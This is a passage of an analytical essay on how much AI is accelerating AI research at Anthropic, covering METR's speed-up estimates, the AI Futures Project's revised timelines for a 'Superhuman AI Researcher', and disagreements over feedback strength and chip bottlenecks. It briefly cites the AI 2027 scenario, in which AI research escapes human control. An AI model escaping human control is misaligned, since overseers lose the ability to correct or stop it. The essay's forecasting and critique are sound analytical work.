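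Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to know exactly how much. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check how it divided the speed-up between AI and other causes.

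### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. By this estimate, the real world was five months ahead of AI 2027, the same group's earlier scenario in which AI research escapes human control.

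The forecasters mainly predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

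They combined several methods. "Research taste" in the table means judgement about which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only paths with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
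| Extending the level of automation at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears, because most of them extend a recent trend and much of the evidence comes from a single company. Such extrapolations have also been both too high and too low in the past, as forecasts of population and solar power show.

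The first row is also doubtful because, less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues then threw out the simulated paths that didn't match and forecast from the rest. That is right if the model is sound and an unlikely path came true. But such a large surprise also suggests that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining paths may match November for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the paths to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

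METR's finding surprised others too. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would also not guarantee that progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues stress that even fully automated research can slow down if ideas get harder to find or chips run short. Automation would remove the human steps, but those are only one of the things that keep p low.

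### Where the estimates really disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing the speed of progress with the strength of a feedback. METR estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs stopped growing. Both can be right, because a company's progress can double in speed with p below 1 if the company also puts far more resources into research.

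The growth of coding agents at OpenAI may be an example. A company can't give them more than 100% of its computing, so a share that rose 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. No such rise can happen again. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but the computing used to run AI agents that do research is a separate input. If Anthropic also shifted much more of its computing to agents, part of its speed-up came from a change it can't repeat.

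Anthropic's August statement and METR's November estimate conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period, so its figure of 1.9 includes causes other than AI. The part due to AI, 1.7, is still below 2, and METR also had data from newer models. They still disagree about how close the July models already were to the threshold.

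Cunningham and colleagues and Naam disagree about how far the feedback is from sustaining itself, with estimates that differ by a factor of three to six. Later evidence from METR supports the stronger estimate. If the feedback were as weak as Naam estimates, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI at Anthropic would be surprising, though the company may not be typical. Naam relied partly on OpenAI's data, and no outsider has published a similar assessment of OpenAI.

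AI research done by AI could delay a levelling-off even if it did not sustain itself forever. If spending on chips stops growing after 2028, leading companies' computing power might grow 1.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. To keep effective computation growing 12.6-fold a year, training methods would then have to improve 7.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which is 2.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

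METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before. If the company's training computation kept growing fivefold a year, its methods must have improved about 3.5 times as fast as before, which would be more than enough to make up for the slower growth in chips. At the bottom of METR's range, where the models improved 1.3 times as fast, the methods improved only 1.8 times as fast, which would not be enough.

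But Anthropic achieved this while its supply of chips was still growing, and its experiments run on those chips. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further acceleration. Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't judge how much of the speed-up would remain if chips were scarce.
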